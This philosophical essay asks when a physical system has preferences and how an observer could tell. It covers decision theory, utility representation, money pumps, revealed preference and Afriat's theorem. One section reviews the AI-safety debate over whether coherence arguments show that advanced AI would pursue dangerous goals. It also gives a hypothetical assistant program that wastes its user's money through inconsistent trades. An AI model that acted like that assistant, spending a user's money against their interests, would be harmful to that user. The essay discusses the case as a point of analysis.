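# Whether physical systems have preferences, and how one could tell what they are

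## Two questions about a system's preferences

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome a chooser could bring about. The chooser maximises utility if it always brings about the available outcome with the highest number. This description doesn't require the chooser to have a mind, so it also fits a rock on a hillside, which maximises a utility function that ranks sitting still above everything else. Similarly, a man who twitches uncontrollably maximises a function that assigns 1 to twitching in exactly the way he does in exactly his situation, and 0 to everything else. Few people would conclude that the rock prefers to sit still or that the man prefers to twitch. To justify rejecting these conclusions, they would need to explain what it takes for a physical system to have preferences and how anyone could find out what those preferences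 are.

Economists use people's preferences to explain and predict what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), some moral philosophers hold that satisfying preferences is the only thing valuable in itself. On that view, we need to know which things have preferences to know what is valuable.

In *On expected utility* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants to defend the idea that an ideally rational person acts as if maximising expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He discusses the rock and the twitching man because this idea looks empty if a rock does the same. He responds by separating two questions that are easily conflated in these examples. The first, about attribution, is whether it makes sense to think of a given physical system S as having preferences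 over a set of alternatives A and, if so, how we can tell what they are. The second, about representation, is whether it is trivial to represent a given set of preferences over A as maximising expected utility.

Carlsmith thinks the examples are persuasive because we don't know how to answer the attribution question. An observer notices that a system's behaviour is compatible with some set of preferences and some utility function. Without a theory of which preferences a system really has, the observer then treats those preferences as serious candidates for the system's own.

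### The basic terms

A system has a preference when it ranks one alternative above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy characterises a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. Ann's preference for tea over coffee is subjective because it is a fact about Ann, not about the merits of tea, and comparative because it involves both drinks, unlike simply liking tea. If she regards the two as equally good, she is indifferent between them. The definition leaves open what must be true of a system, whether Ann or a rock, for it to rank alternatives at all.

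The alternatives are the things ranked. Theorists normally choose them so that no two can hold together, as when Ann gets either tea, coffee or milk. They disagree about what sort of thing the alternatives should be. Economists commonly use bundles of goods, while most philosophers use propositions, which are roughly ways the world could be. The difference matters because preferences between goods can depend on what the goods are for. Whether a woman prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter, so she may be ranking warmth and shelter, and valuing the wood and bricks only as means to them.

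Preferences are complete if, for any two alternatives, the system prefers one of them or is indifferent. Ann's preferences over her three drinks are complete if, for each of the three pairs, she prefers one drink or is indifferent. A person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda has incomplete preferences, and is not necessarily indifferent. If either outcome were made slightly better, an indifferent person would prefer it, but this person may still be unable to say which is worse.

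Transitivity is the condition that rankings carry over, so if Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, she prefers tea to milk. Indifference is supposed to carry over too, but ordinary people seem to break this rule without being very foolish. For example, Ann might be offered 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before it. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and regards them as equally good, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

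A utility function assigns numbers to alternatives, with higher numbers for more preferred ones. If Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, we can assign them 3, 2 and 1. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, points out that 100, 0 and −8 would work just as well, because both lists put the drinks in the right order and we can learn only that order from her choices among drinks.

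The spacing of the numbers matters when the alternatives include lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities. For instance, a coin toss might give Ann tea on heads and milk on tails. If the coin is fair, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 on the 3, 2, 1 list. Coffee also has a utility of 2, so an Ann who maximises expected utility is indifferent between the toss and coffee for sure. On the other list, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 100 + ½ × (−8) = 46 and coffee has a utility of 0, so she would choose the toss. Two utility functions can therefore give the same ranking of drinks but different rankings of bets on drinks. This makes representing someone as maximising expected utility a stronger claim than putting her alternatives in order.

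### Puppies, flowers and mud

Even putting alternatives in order is sometimes impossible. Carlsmith imagines someone who prefers puppies to flowers, flowers to mud, and mud to puppies. A utility function u for this person would have to satisfy three inequalities:

u(puppies) > u(flowers)

u(flowers) > u(mud)

u(mud) > u(puppies)

The values 3, 2 and 1 satisfy the top two lines, but the last line then requires 1 to be greater than 3. No other numbers work, because the top two lines together imply that u(puppies) is greater than u(mud), and the last line requires the opposite. So some preferences can't be represented by any utility function, and the answer to the representation question is no.

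Ordinary tastes can produce cyclic preferences, even when each comparison is sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopper comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The shopper prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other two colours are a tie. The shopper prefers box 2 to box 3 for the green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 for the blue.

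The philosopher Donald Davidson held that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is of "longer than". If "longer than" were not transitive, he asked, what would it mean to measure length with a number? On his view, we must try to interpret people so that their preferences are transitive, and a loop is a sign that we have misread them. This would rule out the puppies example, but only by answering part of the attribution question in advance, since it implies that a system with a stable loop in its rankings does not, to that extent, have preferences.

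Nor does the "no" rest on loops alone. Suppose a man ranks puppies above flowers and flowers above mud, with no cycle anywhere. Now offer him two lotteries on one fair coin. Each yields flowers on tails; on heads, one yields puppies and the other yields mud. If he prefers the lottery with mud in it, a function that represents him as maximising expected utility would have to satisfy

½ u(mud) + ½ u(flowers) > ½ u(puppies) + ½ u(flowers).

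If we cancel the flowers term from both sides, u(mud) must exceed u(puppies), which contradicts his direct ranking of the two. He violates a condition that decision theorists call independence, which says that an outcome you would get either way should not affect which lottery you prefer. Carlsmith grants that real people often violate independence, though usually less blatantly. A defender of Davidson's approach could reply that satisfying independence is also part of having preferences. Every set of preferences would then be representable, but only because preference had been defined so demandingly.

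### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes

Which preferences can we represent, then? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known answer in 1944. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, where a certainty counts as a lottery with only one outcome. It requires completeness, transitivity, independence and one more condition, continuity. Continuity rules out anything infinitely good or bad by comparison with the rest. If you prefer puppies to flowers to mud, there must be some risk of mud small enough that you would still gamble on puppies instead of taking flowers for certain, and some chance of puppies small enough that you would rather have the flowers. (*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a further condition, that only the final probabilities matter and not how many stages the lottery has; Carlsmith relies on it inside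 the proof.)

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

The proof constructs the utility function. Suppose a woman prefers puppies to frogs, frogs to flowers, and flowers to mud. Puppies, the best of these, get a utility of 1, and mud, the worst, gets 0. We then ask her at what probability p she would be indifferent between frogs for certain and a lottery with a chance p of puppies and otherwise mud. Her answer is the utility of frogs, and the same question about flowers gives theirs. If she answers 0.8 for frogs and 0.1 for flowers, a coin toss between the two has an expected utility of 0.45, so if she meets the conditions she must prefer it to a 40% chance of puppies with mud otherwise.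 She could easily fail that test, so having preferences of this kind is an achievement.

Every step of the construction, however, relies on her preferences. Somebody had to know which alternative she ranked highest and at what probability she became indifferent. With a rock in her place, the procedure can't begin, because the theorem gives no way to tell from the rock's mass, temperature or position which of the four alternatives it likes best, or whether it has preferences at all. The theorem starts with something that already has preferences and establishes what follows if those preferences are orderly. Carlsmith writes that the theorems "aren't about" the attribution question and that they assume a preference-haver.

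He calls that question hard and does not try to answer it, though he thinks it plausible that it has an answer. He does claim that a rock has no preferences, and that a twitching man does not really rank a world with exactly these twitches above all others. He supports the claim about the man with a thought experiment about pressing one of two buttons, but gives no argument for the claim about the rock. That claim is a judgement about a clear case, which a theory of preference would be expected to respect or explain away. His distinction establishes the narrower point that a utility function can't be shown to represent the rock's preferences merely by fitting its behaviour.

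### What an observer has to settle first

People keep confusing these two very different questions, partly because an observer never starts with a set of preferences to test. The observer sees only behaviour, such as a hand moving towards an apple and away from a banana. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that if the person wrongly believed the banana was made of wax, the movement is no evidence that she prefers apples to real bananas. If she was indifferent and picked at random, it is no evidence of a preference at all. The theorem also requires preferences over a vast number of lotteries that she will never face.

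The alternatives themselves are also unknown. Lara Buchak's survey *Decision Theory* illustrates this with Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He chooses staying at home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. And he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. If we list these as three alternatives, his preferences form a cycle, as in the puppies-flowers-mud example, and no utility function represents them.

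Yet Maurice's reasons are easy to follow. He finds staying at home pleasant when he could have gone to Rome, but humiliating when he could have gone climbing. Buchak concludes that the problem contains at least four alternatives, since staying at home counts as two. The same three choices then fit a single ranking, from most to least preferred: home-instead-of-Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home-instead-of-mountaineering. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking.

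Once staying at home is split into two alternatives, completeness requires Maurice to rank them against each other. He can never face a choice between them, since each is defined by what else was on offer, so no behaviour could directly reveal that preference. If the observer may fill in such preferences at will and split alternatives as finely as she likes, she can interpret any run of choices as consistent. The clear "no" to the representation question therefore holds only for a fixed list of alternatives, and the movements alone do not determine that list. The twitching man's alternatives might be health and illness, or his arm moving and his arm staying still, or this precise jerk at this precise moment and every other jerk he might have made.

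Buchak reports that most philosophers accept some limit on the splitting, and they have proposed rules for it. Broome's rule counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. James Dreier's counts them as different only if the agent has a preference between them, and Philip Pettit's only if they differ in some property that the agent desires or wants to avoid. To apply Dreier's rule or Pettit's, the observer must already know something about what Maurice prefers or desires. Broome's rule doesn't require this, but it applies an outside standard of reasonable preference to Maurice, who may care about things that no reasonable person would. Under any of these rules, an observer has to assume an answer to part of the attribution question before checking whether a system's choices are consistent.

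## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility

An observer who may choose the alternatives can make an odd run of choices like Maurice's consistent. She can also write down a utility function for any behaviour, knowing only what the system does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explains how in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018).

### Reading a utility function off a policy

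The recipe starts with the system's policy, which is the rule giving the action it takes after every possible history. A history is the full sequence of states and actions so far, as opposed to the state of the world right now. For a history h and an action a, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system earns U at each step, and its total is the sum. Consider an agent that twitches its arm left and then right. A policy also has to cover histories that never come about, so suppose that if the arm had gone right first, the agent would have twitched left next. Over two steps the arm could move in four ways:

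| Movements | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| left, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the agent's actual behaviour earns a total of 2. Every other policy also maximises a utility built this way, at least while the number of steps is fixed, because the policy earns 1 at each step and no action ever earns more. The numbers in the table would be the same whether the arm belonged to a person, a robot or a puppet.

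The observer had to look at the behaviour before she could assign the utilities, so she can't learn anything about the agent from the function that she didn't already know from the policy. One reader of Shah's post calls it the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the gunman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

Utility functions are normally useful because they are shorter than the choices they summarise. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so a list of someone's choices between them has 45 entries. If her choices are transitive, a ranking with ten entries is enough. If she also meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, ten numbers determine her choices among infinitely many lotteries. Shah regards this compression as the theorem's purpose. His own construction doesn't compress anything, because the function needs an entry for every possible history, just as the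 policy does. With two possible twitches at each step, there are over a million possible histories after 20 steps.

Another reader thought this counted against the example. An agent with a patternless policy would have to store it as a table, and after 300 twitches the table would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. So any intelligent system we could build must be less arbitrary. Shah replied that a robot could still twitch at random. A random number generator wired to its motors would produce patternless movement without a table.

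Random behaviour slightly limits the recipe. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at some step to decide between twitching left and right. The observer can give both actions a 1, but then a robot that always twitched left would do just as well. No other numbers would make the coin toss the only best choice, because its expected utility is the average of the two actions' utilities, and an average never exceeds the larger of them. Once the coin has landed, however, she can give a 1 to the exact twitches the robot made. She can also describe a robot that breaks down as maximising a function that gave a 1 to breaking at that moment.

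This is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Most of the theorem's conditions concern lotteries, and the observer never sees the agent choose between lotteries over whole histories. She sees only one history happen. The only remaining condition is transitivity, which she satisfies by ranking the actual history above all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives this version of the result.

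### When the agent's own actions can end the process

The step-by-step version needs a correction. In a comment on Shah's post, a co-author of an earlier paper containing the same construction pointed out that the function can go wrong if an action ends the process.

Suppose the agent's second twitch switches it off. By following its policy, it earns 1 + 1 = 2. If it had made the opposite twitch at step 2, it would have kept running for three more steps. It would have earned 0 for deviating, but the policy also covers the histories that follow a deviation, so the agent could have resumed following it and earned 1 at each remaining step, for a total of 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. The policy therefore no longer maximises the function that the observer derived from it.

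Setting utility to 0 at every step after the first deviation fixes this. The deviating agent then earns 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, however long it keeps running. In general, an agent that obeys the policy for k steps and then deviates earns k, while an agent that always obeys earns at least k + 1, because the process was still running at step k + 1. Shah accepted the point and explained that he had assumed the process never ends. In that case the original function also works, because an agent that loses a point can never make it up.

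### Giving everything the same number

An even simpler way to represent behaviour is with a utility function that assigns the same value, such as 0 or 7, to everything. Whatever the arm does, no other movement would have scored higher, so the agent has maximised utility. An observer can write down this function without knowing the policy or even watching the arm.

This constant function fits in a weaker sense than Shah's, which makes the agent's behaviour the single best option. The constant function makes all behaviour equally good, so it gives no reason to expect one movement over another. Still, before learning anything about what the agent is like, someone who wants to infer a reward from its policy already has two reward functions that fit it perfectly.

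Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives three ways that a creature twitching on the ground might be maximising a utility. It might want to make the right twitch in each detailed situation, regardless of what happens next. It might care about the whole unfolding of the universe and want the one that is occurring, twitches included. Or it might be indifferent between all outcomes. A constant utility function represents this indifference, which is still an evaluation, but the same function fits the movements of a creature that has no preferences and doesn't evaluate left and right at all.

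### Ranking arm positions instead of histories

Shah's function depends on treating histories as the alternatives. Suppose instead that utility can depend only on where the arm is at each step, with a value L for left and R for right. The agent's behaviour, left and then right, earns L + R. For this to beat going left twice, we need

L + R > 2L, so R > L.

For it to beat going right twice, we need

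L + R > 2R, so L > R.

No numbers satisfy both requirements. The behaviour can tie for best only if L = R, which is the constant function again. So an agent that was trivial to represent when the alternatives were histories can be represented only as indifferent when they are arm positions.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses an even stricter setting, in which utility depends only on the state at one final moment. Suppose an agent steers towards final state A when it could have reached B, and from another starting point steers towards B when it could have reached A. If it is maximising a utility of this kind, A must be worth at least as much as B and B at least as much as A, so they are worth the same. We can therefore infer from its behaviour that the agent either is indifferent between A and B or isn't maximising such a utility.

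One difficulty with requiring utility to depend only on states is that people care about histories. Grace imagines someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because she wants to spend some time in Paris and then come back. A utility function that depends only on the final state can't represent that preference. Judged by the final state alone, she is back where she started with less money, and the airline might claim to have exploited her. Shah likewise says that utilities over snapshots of the world can't capture everything we care about, and sees no reason to assume that an AI system would have such utilities.

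A detailed enough snapshot also contains traces of the past. The traveller has a stamp in her passport and memories of the trip, and an arm that has twitched left may have a slightly more worn joint. The observer can then treat "right, with signs of an earlier left" as a state and give it a utility of 1, so any behaviour can again be described as maximising a utility. Shah doubts that limiting utility to states would help unless the states were very coarse and included only features that humans care about. The observer would then be choosing which features of the world matter to the agent.

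### Paying to swap fruit in a circle

The same dependence on alternatives appears in a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with what she started with and less money. In Carlsmith's version, a person pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, another dollar to swap the orange for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. If each payment shows that she prefers the fruit she receives, her preferences form a loop like the one through puppies, flowers and mud, and no ranking of the three fruits fits them.

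But the swaps happened at three different times, t1, t2 and t3. If we treat a fruit at one time as a different alternative from the same fruit at another, her utility function only has to satisfy

u(orange at t1) > u(apple at t1)

u(pear at t2) > u(orange at t2)

u(apple at t3) > u(pear at t3).

There are now six alternatives and none appears twice, so there is no loop. We can assign a utility of 2 to each fruit she receives, 0 to each fruit she gives up, and 1 to a dollar. Every swap then leaves her better off by 1. The apple she gave away at t1 and the apple she bought at t3 now count as different goods, so she is no more inconsistent than someone who sells a coat in spring and buys one in autumn.

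Even the version without dates shows a loop only if her payments reveal strict preferences. Someone indifferent to both fruit and money might hand over three dollars for no reason, and a constant utility function would represent her. To rule this out, the observer must know that she would rather keep a dollar than lose it for nothing. The trades can therefore show that a person's preferences are inconsistent only if we already know at least one of her preferences.

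The philosopher James Dreier made the general point in a 1996 paper on rational preference, which Carlsmith cites for this example. Dreier worried that fine individuation, which means counting two alternatives as different because of small differences such as when they are offered, makes the conditions of decision theory trivial. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y, later Y over Z, and later still Z over X. Her choices form a cycle only if the Y she took was the same thing as the Y she had turned down. But the two were offered at different times, and other differences between the occasions might have mattered to her. Dreier concludes that no behaviour could ever show someone's preferences to be intransitive.

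An observer might try to show that the fruit swapper's preferences form a loop by testing the comparisons that the dated ranking leaves open. Before any trading starts, the observer could ask the swapper to choose between an apple at t1 and an apple at t3, and do the same for oranges and pears. If the swapper is indifferent about the dates every time, the dates no longer separate the alternatives and the preferences form a loop again. But someone defending the utility description can still count an apple at t3 chosen in advance and an apple at t3 received for a pear as different alternatives. More testing doesn't help as long as each test can create new alternatives.

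### Can a rule stop the splitting?

Dreier's solution is to ask the woman whether she was drawing such fine distinctions. If she says that an apple is an apple whatever the time, then her preferences really are circular. This is sensible advice for dealing with people, but a twitching robot can't answer, and even the woman's answer helps only if it reports what she prefers. Speaking is also behaviour, so an observer has the same problem interpreting her words as interpreting her trades.

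The rules that Buchak describes are meant to settle the matter in principle. Broome's rule distinguishes two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A date alone seems a poor reason to prefer one apple to another, so the rule would merge the six dated fruits back into three and restore the loop. If the swapper had eaten a large lunch between t1 and t3, however, the rule could allow the distinction, because hunger is a good reason to want an apple more. The rule would also disqualify Shah's function for the twitching arm, since nothing makes it reasonable to prefer a leftward twitch after one history and a rightward twitch after another.

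These verdicts may be wrong about an agent with strange tastes. Grace describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. She points out that this creature isn't incoherent and faces no pressure from within to change. Under Broome's rule, a red ball would presumably count as the same good on any day, so the creature would have two exchange rates for one good. Broome could reply that his rule is meant to describe rational agents, who don't care about Tuesdays. But someone trying to find out what this creature prefers would still have to record that it values red balls more on Tuesdays.

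Dreier's rule, which distinguishes alternatives by the agent's own preferences, handles the creature correctly. The creature prefers a red ball on Tuesday to a red ball on Wednesday, so they are different alternatives. But we can't apply the rule to the fruit swapper until we know whether she cares about the dates. The problem is worse for the twitching agent. If it has no preference between any two histories, the rule merges all of them into one alternative and only a constant function remains. If it actually ranks histories by their exact twitches, Shah's function is legitimate. We would have to know which of these is true before applying a rule that was supposed to help us find out. Neither Dreier's rule nor Broome's rules out the constant function, which fits however few alternatives there are.

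Carlsmith imagines himself as the trader: if he loses money in a circle of swaps, he can always say that he just likes it when fruit changes hands. "But do I?" he asks. He can rebut the charge of irrationality this way, but if he doesn't care about fruit changing hands, he has still lost money for nothing. His question makes sense only if his preferences are more than a ranking that fits what he did.

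### Does being representable imply having goals?

Shah used the construction in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Coherence arguments hold that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. Many people inferred that a very intelligent AI would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and concluded that it would pursue goals, which would be dangerous.

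Shah objects that looking like an expected utility maximiser rules out no behaviour. A robot that twitches constantly qualifies, and so does an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Neither seems to pursue a goal or to have preferences in the ordinary sense. He adds that asking which of two histories such an agent would choose doesn't help, because we could ask the same about a rock. Assuming that the agent is intelligent doesn't help either, because it might have an excellent model of how the world will develop and never use it to decide what to do. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems, and no theorem about utility implies it.

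One reader objected that the argument is weaker if we know everything a system would do, even in situations that never arise. Shah conceded that maximising expected utility is then a real constraint, but he thought that inferring danger from it would still require further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

*There are no coherence theorems* attacks the same line of thought by denying that the theorems it appeals to exist. How much this matters depends again on what the alternatives are. If they are whole histories, every agent counts as a maximiser, so a theorem showing that non-maximisers lose out would apply to nobody. If they are three fruits, some agents are not maximisers, and it matters whether any theorem shows that they must lose out.

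*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object perfectly maximises some function, such as the one that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to all others. It argues that we should instead ask whether it is useful to model the object as a maximiser. If it is, the object's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person modelling it. This explains why the twitching robot doesn't seem goal-directed, since the function that fits it is no easier to use than a recording of its movements. But this test makes goal-directedness depend partly on what the observer finds useful.

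#### Grace on preferences inside the system

Grace defends a version of the coherence argument but does not dispute Shah's construction. She objects to treating the issue as one of logical implication. If a maximiser could behave in any way, it follows only that no behaviour has zero probability, and coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

She thinks it would do so by acting on preferences inside the system. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. An outside observer can make this look coherent in several ways, for instance by supposing the program likes agreeing to things. But if its motivations are actually to get the user a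 membership, to get a better one and to save money, and it weighs these inconsistently from one comparison to the next, then by its own standards it is giving money away for nothing. If it can notice this and alter itself, it has a reason to change.

She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy sitting there. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but we would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. Similarly, two creatures might make the same twitches while only one has a conflict to resolve.

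Grace guesses that a creature that becomes more coherent will usually end up close to where it started. If it used to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting some exact sequence of trades, or wanting to twitch. And since it no longer works against itself, it should pursue what it wants more effectively. She offers these as plausible hypotheses and doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It has evidently not been strong enough to stop people from commonly violating independence in the Allais paradox, which involves a pair of choices between lotteries.

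The argument gives a good reason not to treat coherent-looking behaviour as proof of coherent preferences. But it works only if the creature contains preferences that could conflict, and Grace says the coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences. She is unsure what makes part of a mechanism a preference, and suggests that it may have to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Her reply therefore describes what to expect of systems that have preferences, but doesn't settle whether a given twitching creature has any.

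#### Whether training removes strange preferences

In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers whose coherence arguments Shah had criticised, commented on the post that it missed the point. Suppose an AI will pay a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, a banana for a cherry, and a cherry for an apple. Developers commonly train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things out and training strengthens whatever scores well. If the score depends on later outcomes, strategies that go round in circles do badly and training removes them. Yudkowsky thinks this is also why biological organisms mostly act as if they had ranked desires. We could always imagine a system with an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training in almost any environment would eliminate it.

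Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts, first that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and second that a sufficiently competent agent of that kind will behave in the worrying ways people predict. He said Yudkowsky's point about training is a good argument for the first part, but it is an additional premise about what the agent cares about, which coherence alone doesn't provide. He imagined teenagers in a pretend stock market who don't care how much play money they finish with and only want the share prices to show funny numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody bothered to take.

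A third participant answered that such pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who did care about it. That is plausible, but it relies on the same kind of premise, this time that the market removes players who ignore money. The disagreement about the mathematics is small. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and denies only that the theorems show this.

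Yudkowsky's premise is useful because it draws on something other than the system's present behaviour. If a system's training penalised waste, that is evidence against the view that it prefers circular trades. But this evidence is limited, because training can reward only what the system does in the situations it meets there. Two rankings of histories that lead to the same actions in those situations will score equally well, however much they differ in other situations.

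## Preference as a pattern of choices

On the revealed-preference view, which is common in economics, a preference is just a pattern of choices. To prefer x to y is to choose x when y is available, so two rankings that would lead to the same choices in every situation count as the same preferences.

In older theories, Ann's preference for tea explained why she chose it, and an observer could ask whether her choices matched her preferences. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory instead starts from choice and treats a preference ordering as a formal representation of it. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this reversal in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists had once explained decisions by the amount of pleasure people expected from each option. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure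 accurately and recommended using only rankings. Samuelson wanted to define the rankings themselves by choices, so that economists wouldn't have to mention mental states. Most economists did not follow him that far, and he may later have changed his mind.

If he was right, the attribution question and the representation question are almost the same. An observer who knows what a system would choose from every set of options only has to check whether those choices fit a ranking. If they do, that ranking is the system's preferences. The questions still differ slightly, because the observer must first decide which of the system's movements are choices and what alternatives it had.

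Anyone who defines preference as a pattern of choices must also decide whether hypothetical choices count. If only actual choices do, Ann has no preference between tea and milk until someone offers her both. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma defines the view more broadly, to include what someone would choose if faced with the options. Ann can then have a preference she has never acted on, but it won't appear in any record of her past behaviour.

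### What makes choices consistent

Suppose Ann picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and milk. If the café runs out of coffee, she should still pick tea, since she didn't want coffee anyway. Decision theorists call this property α. Property β covers ties. If she would accept either tea or milk from a short menu, then after more drinks are added she should accept both or neither. Together, the two properties are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP): if Ann chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y while rejecting x from another menu containing both.

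A shopper's menu is every bundle of goods she can afford, given the prices and her income. The bundle she buys is directly revealed preferred to any other bundle that would have cost no more. Suppose she has 10 to spend each month. In March, tea costs 1 a packet and cake costs 2 a slice, and she buys 2 packets and 4 slices. In April the prices are reversed, and she buys 4 packets and 2 slices. At March prices, April's bundle would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8, so she could have bought it in March and had 2 left over. At April prices, March's bundle would also have cost 8. She has therefore revealed a preference for each bundle over the other, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP).

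Inconsistencies can also involve three or more bundles, like the loop through puppies, flowers and mud. The strong axiom, SARP, rules these out by linking comparisons into chains. If a chain leads from x to y, the shopper must never directly reveal a preference for y over x. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) defines a more lenient version, the generalised axiom, or GARP. Under GARP, a chain from x to y means only that she must never buy y when x is strictly cheaper. This allows a loop of bundles that all cost the same, because the shopper might be indifferent between them.

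### Afriat's theorem

Economists observe only some of a shopper's possible choices, as a finite list of prices and purchases. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat 1964) gives the classic account of when a utility function fits such a list. It fits if, on each occasion, no bundle the shopper could afford had a higher utility than the one she bought.

A constant function would fit every list, so the theorem applies only to functions that are locally non-satiated, meaning that for any bundle there is a slightly different one with a higher utility. A shopper who maximizes such a function always spends her whole budget. By the theorem, a function of this kind fits the list if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP.

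It is easy to see that maximising utility leads to GARP, since someone who buys the best affordable bundle can't go round a loop of strict improvements. The surprising part is the reverse, which Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, prove in two new ways. Let pᵢ be the prices on occasion i and xᵢ the bundle bought. Define

aᵢⱼ = pᵢ · (xⱼ − xᵢ),

which is how much more bundle j would have cost than bundle i at the prices on occasion i. If the purchases satisfy GARP, we can find a number φᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions,

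φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢaᵢⱼ.

These numbers give us a utility function. The utility u(x) of any bundle x is the smallest value of φᵢ + λᵢpᵢ · (x − xᵢ) across all the occasions i on the list. The inequalities ensure that u(xᵢ) = φᵢ. Any bundle that the shopper could have afforded on occasion i cost no more than xᵢ, so its value for that occasion is at most φᵢ, and its utility can't be higher than that. She therefore bought a bundle with at least as much utility as any other she could afford.

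The function is also continuous, increases with the amount of every good, and is concave, which implies that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. So if any locally non-satiated function fits a finite list of purchases, one with these properties does too, and we can't tell from the purchases that the shopper's tastes lack them.

Unlike Shah's construction, Afriat's can fail to find a utility function that fits the choices, because his theorem treats a packet of tea in March as the same good as a packet in April. So we can't explain the shopper's violation of WARP by saying that she likes tea more in April.

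But we may learn very little when a shopper passes the test. Suppose a second shopper with the same budget and prices buys 6 packets and 2 slices in March, then 2 packets and 6 slices in April. Each month she spends 10, and the other month's bundle would have cost 14. She satisfies GARP because she couldn't afford either bundle in the month she bought the other. Both of the extra costs aᵢⱼ are 4, so if we set each λ to 1, the two utilities only have to be within 4 of each other. We can give March's bundle 3 and April's 0, or the other way round. Fostel and colleagues warn against reading much into the constructed function for this reason. If a shopper could never afford any of her other bundles when she bought one, we can find functions that rank her bundles in any order.

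### How often random choices look consistent

Suppose a system with no preferences flips a fair coin to choose between every pair of options. With three options there are three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 equally likely patterns of choice. Two are loops, one in each direction, and the other six each match a ranking. In general, n options have n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) possible rankings, and the number of patterns doubles with each additional pair.

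| Options | Pairs | Patterns | Rankings | Share of patterns that are intransitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 88.3% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 97.8% |

With three options, a system that flips a coin for each pair looks consistent three times out of four. With ten options, which make 45 pairs, it does so about once in 9.7 million attempts. An observer who finds no loops among ten options can therefore dismiss coin-flipping. But the system might have shuffled the options once and followed that order. Such a system would never produce a loop, and on the revealed-preference view its preferences are as genuine as Ann's.

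A system that ignores the options altogether can also look consistent. For example, a mechanical arm might always pick up whichever of two blocks is on the left. An experimenter offers it three pairs, listed here from left to right: red and green, green and blue, red and blue. It picks up red, green and red, which fits the ranking red, green, blue. If she swaps the blocks in the last pair, the arm picks up blue instead of red, and its choices form a loop. Of the eight ways to lay out the three pairs, six produce a ranking and two produce a loop, just as with the coin.

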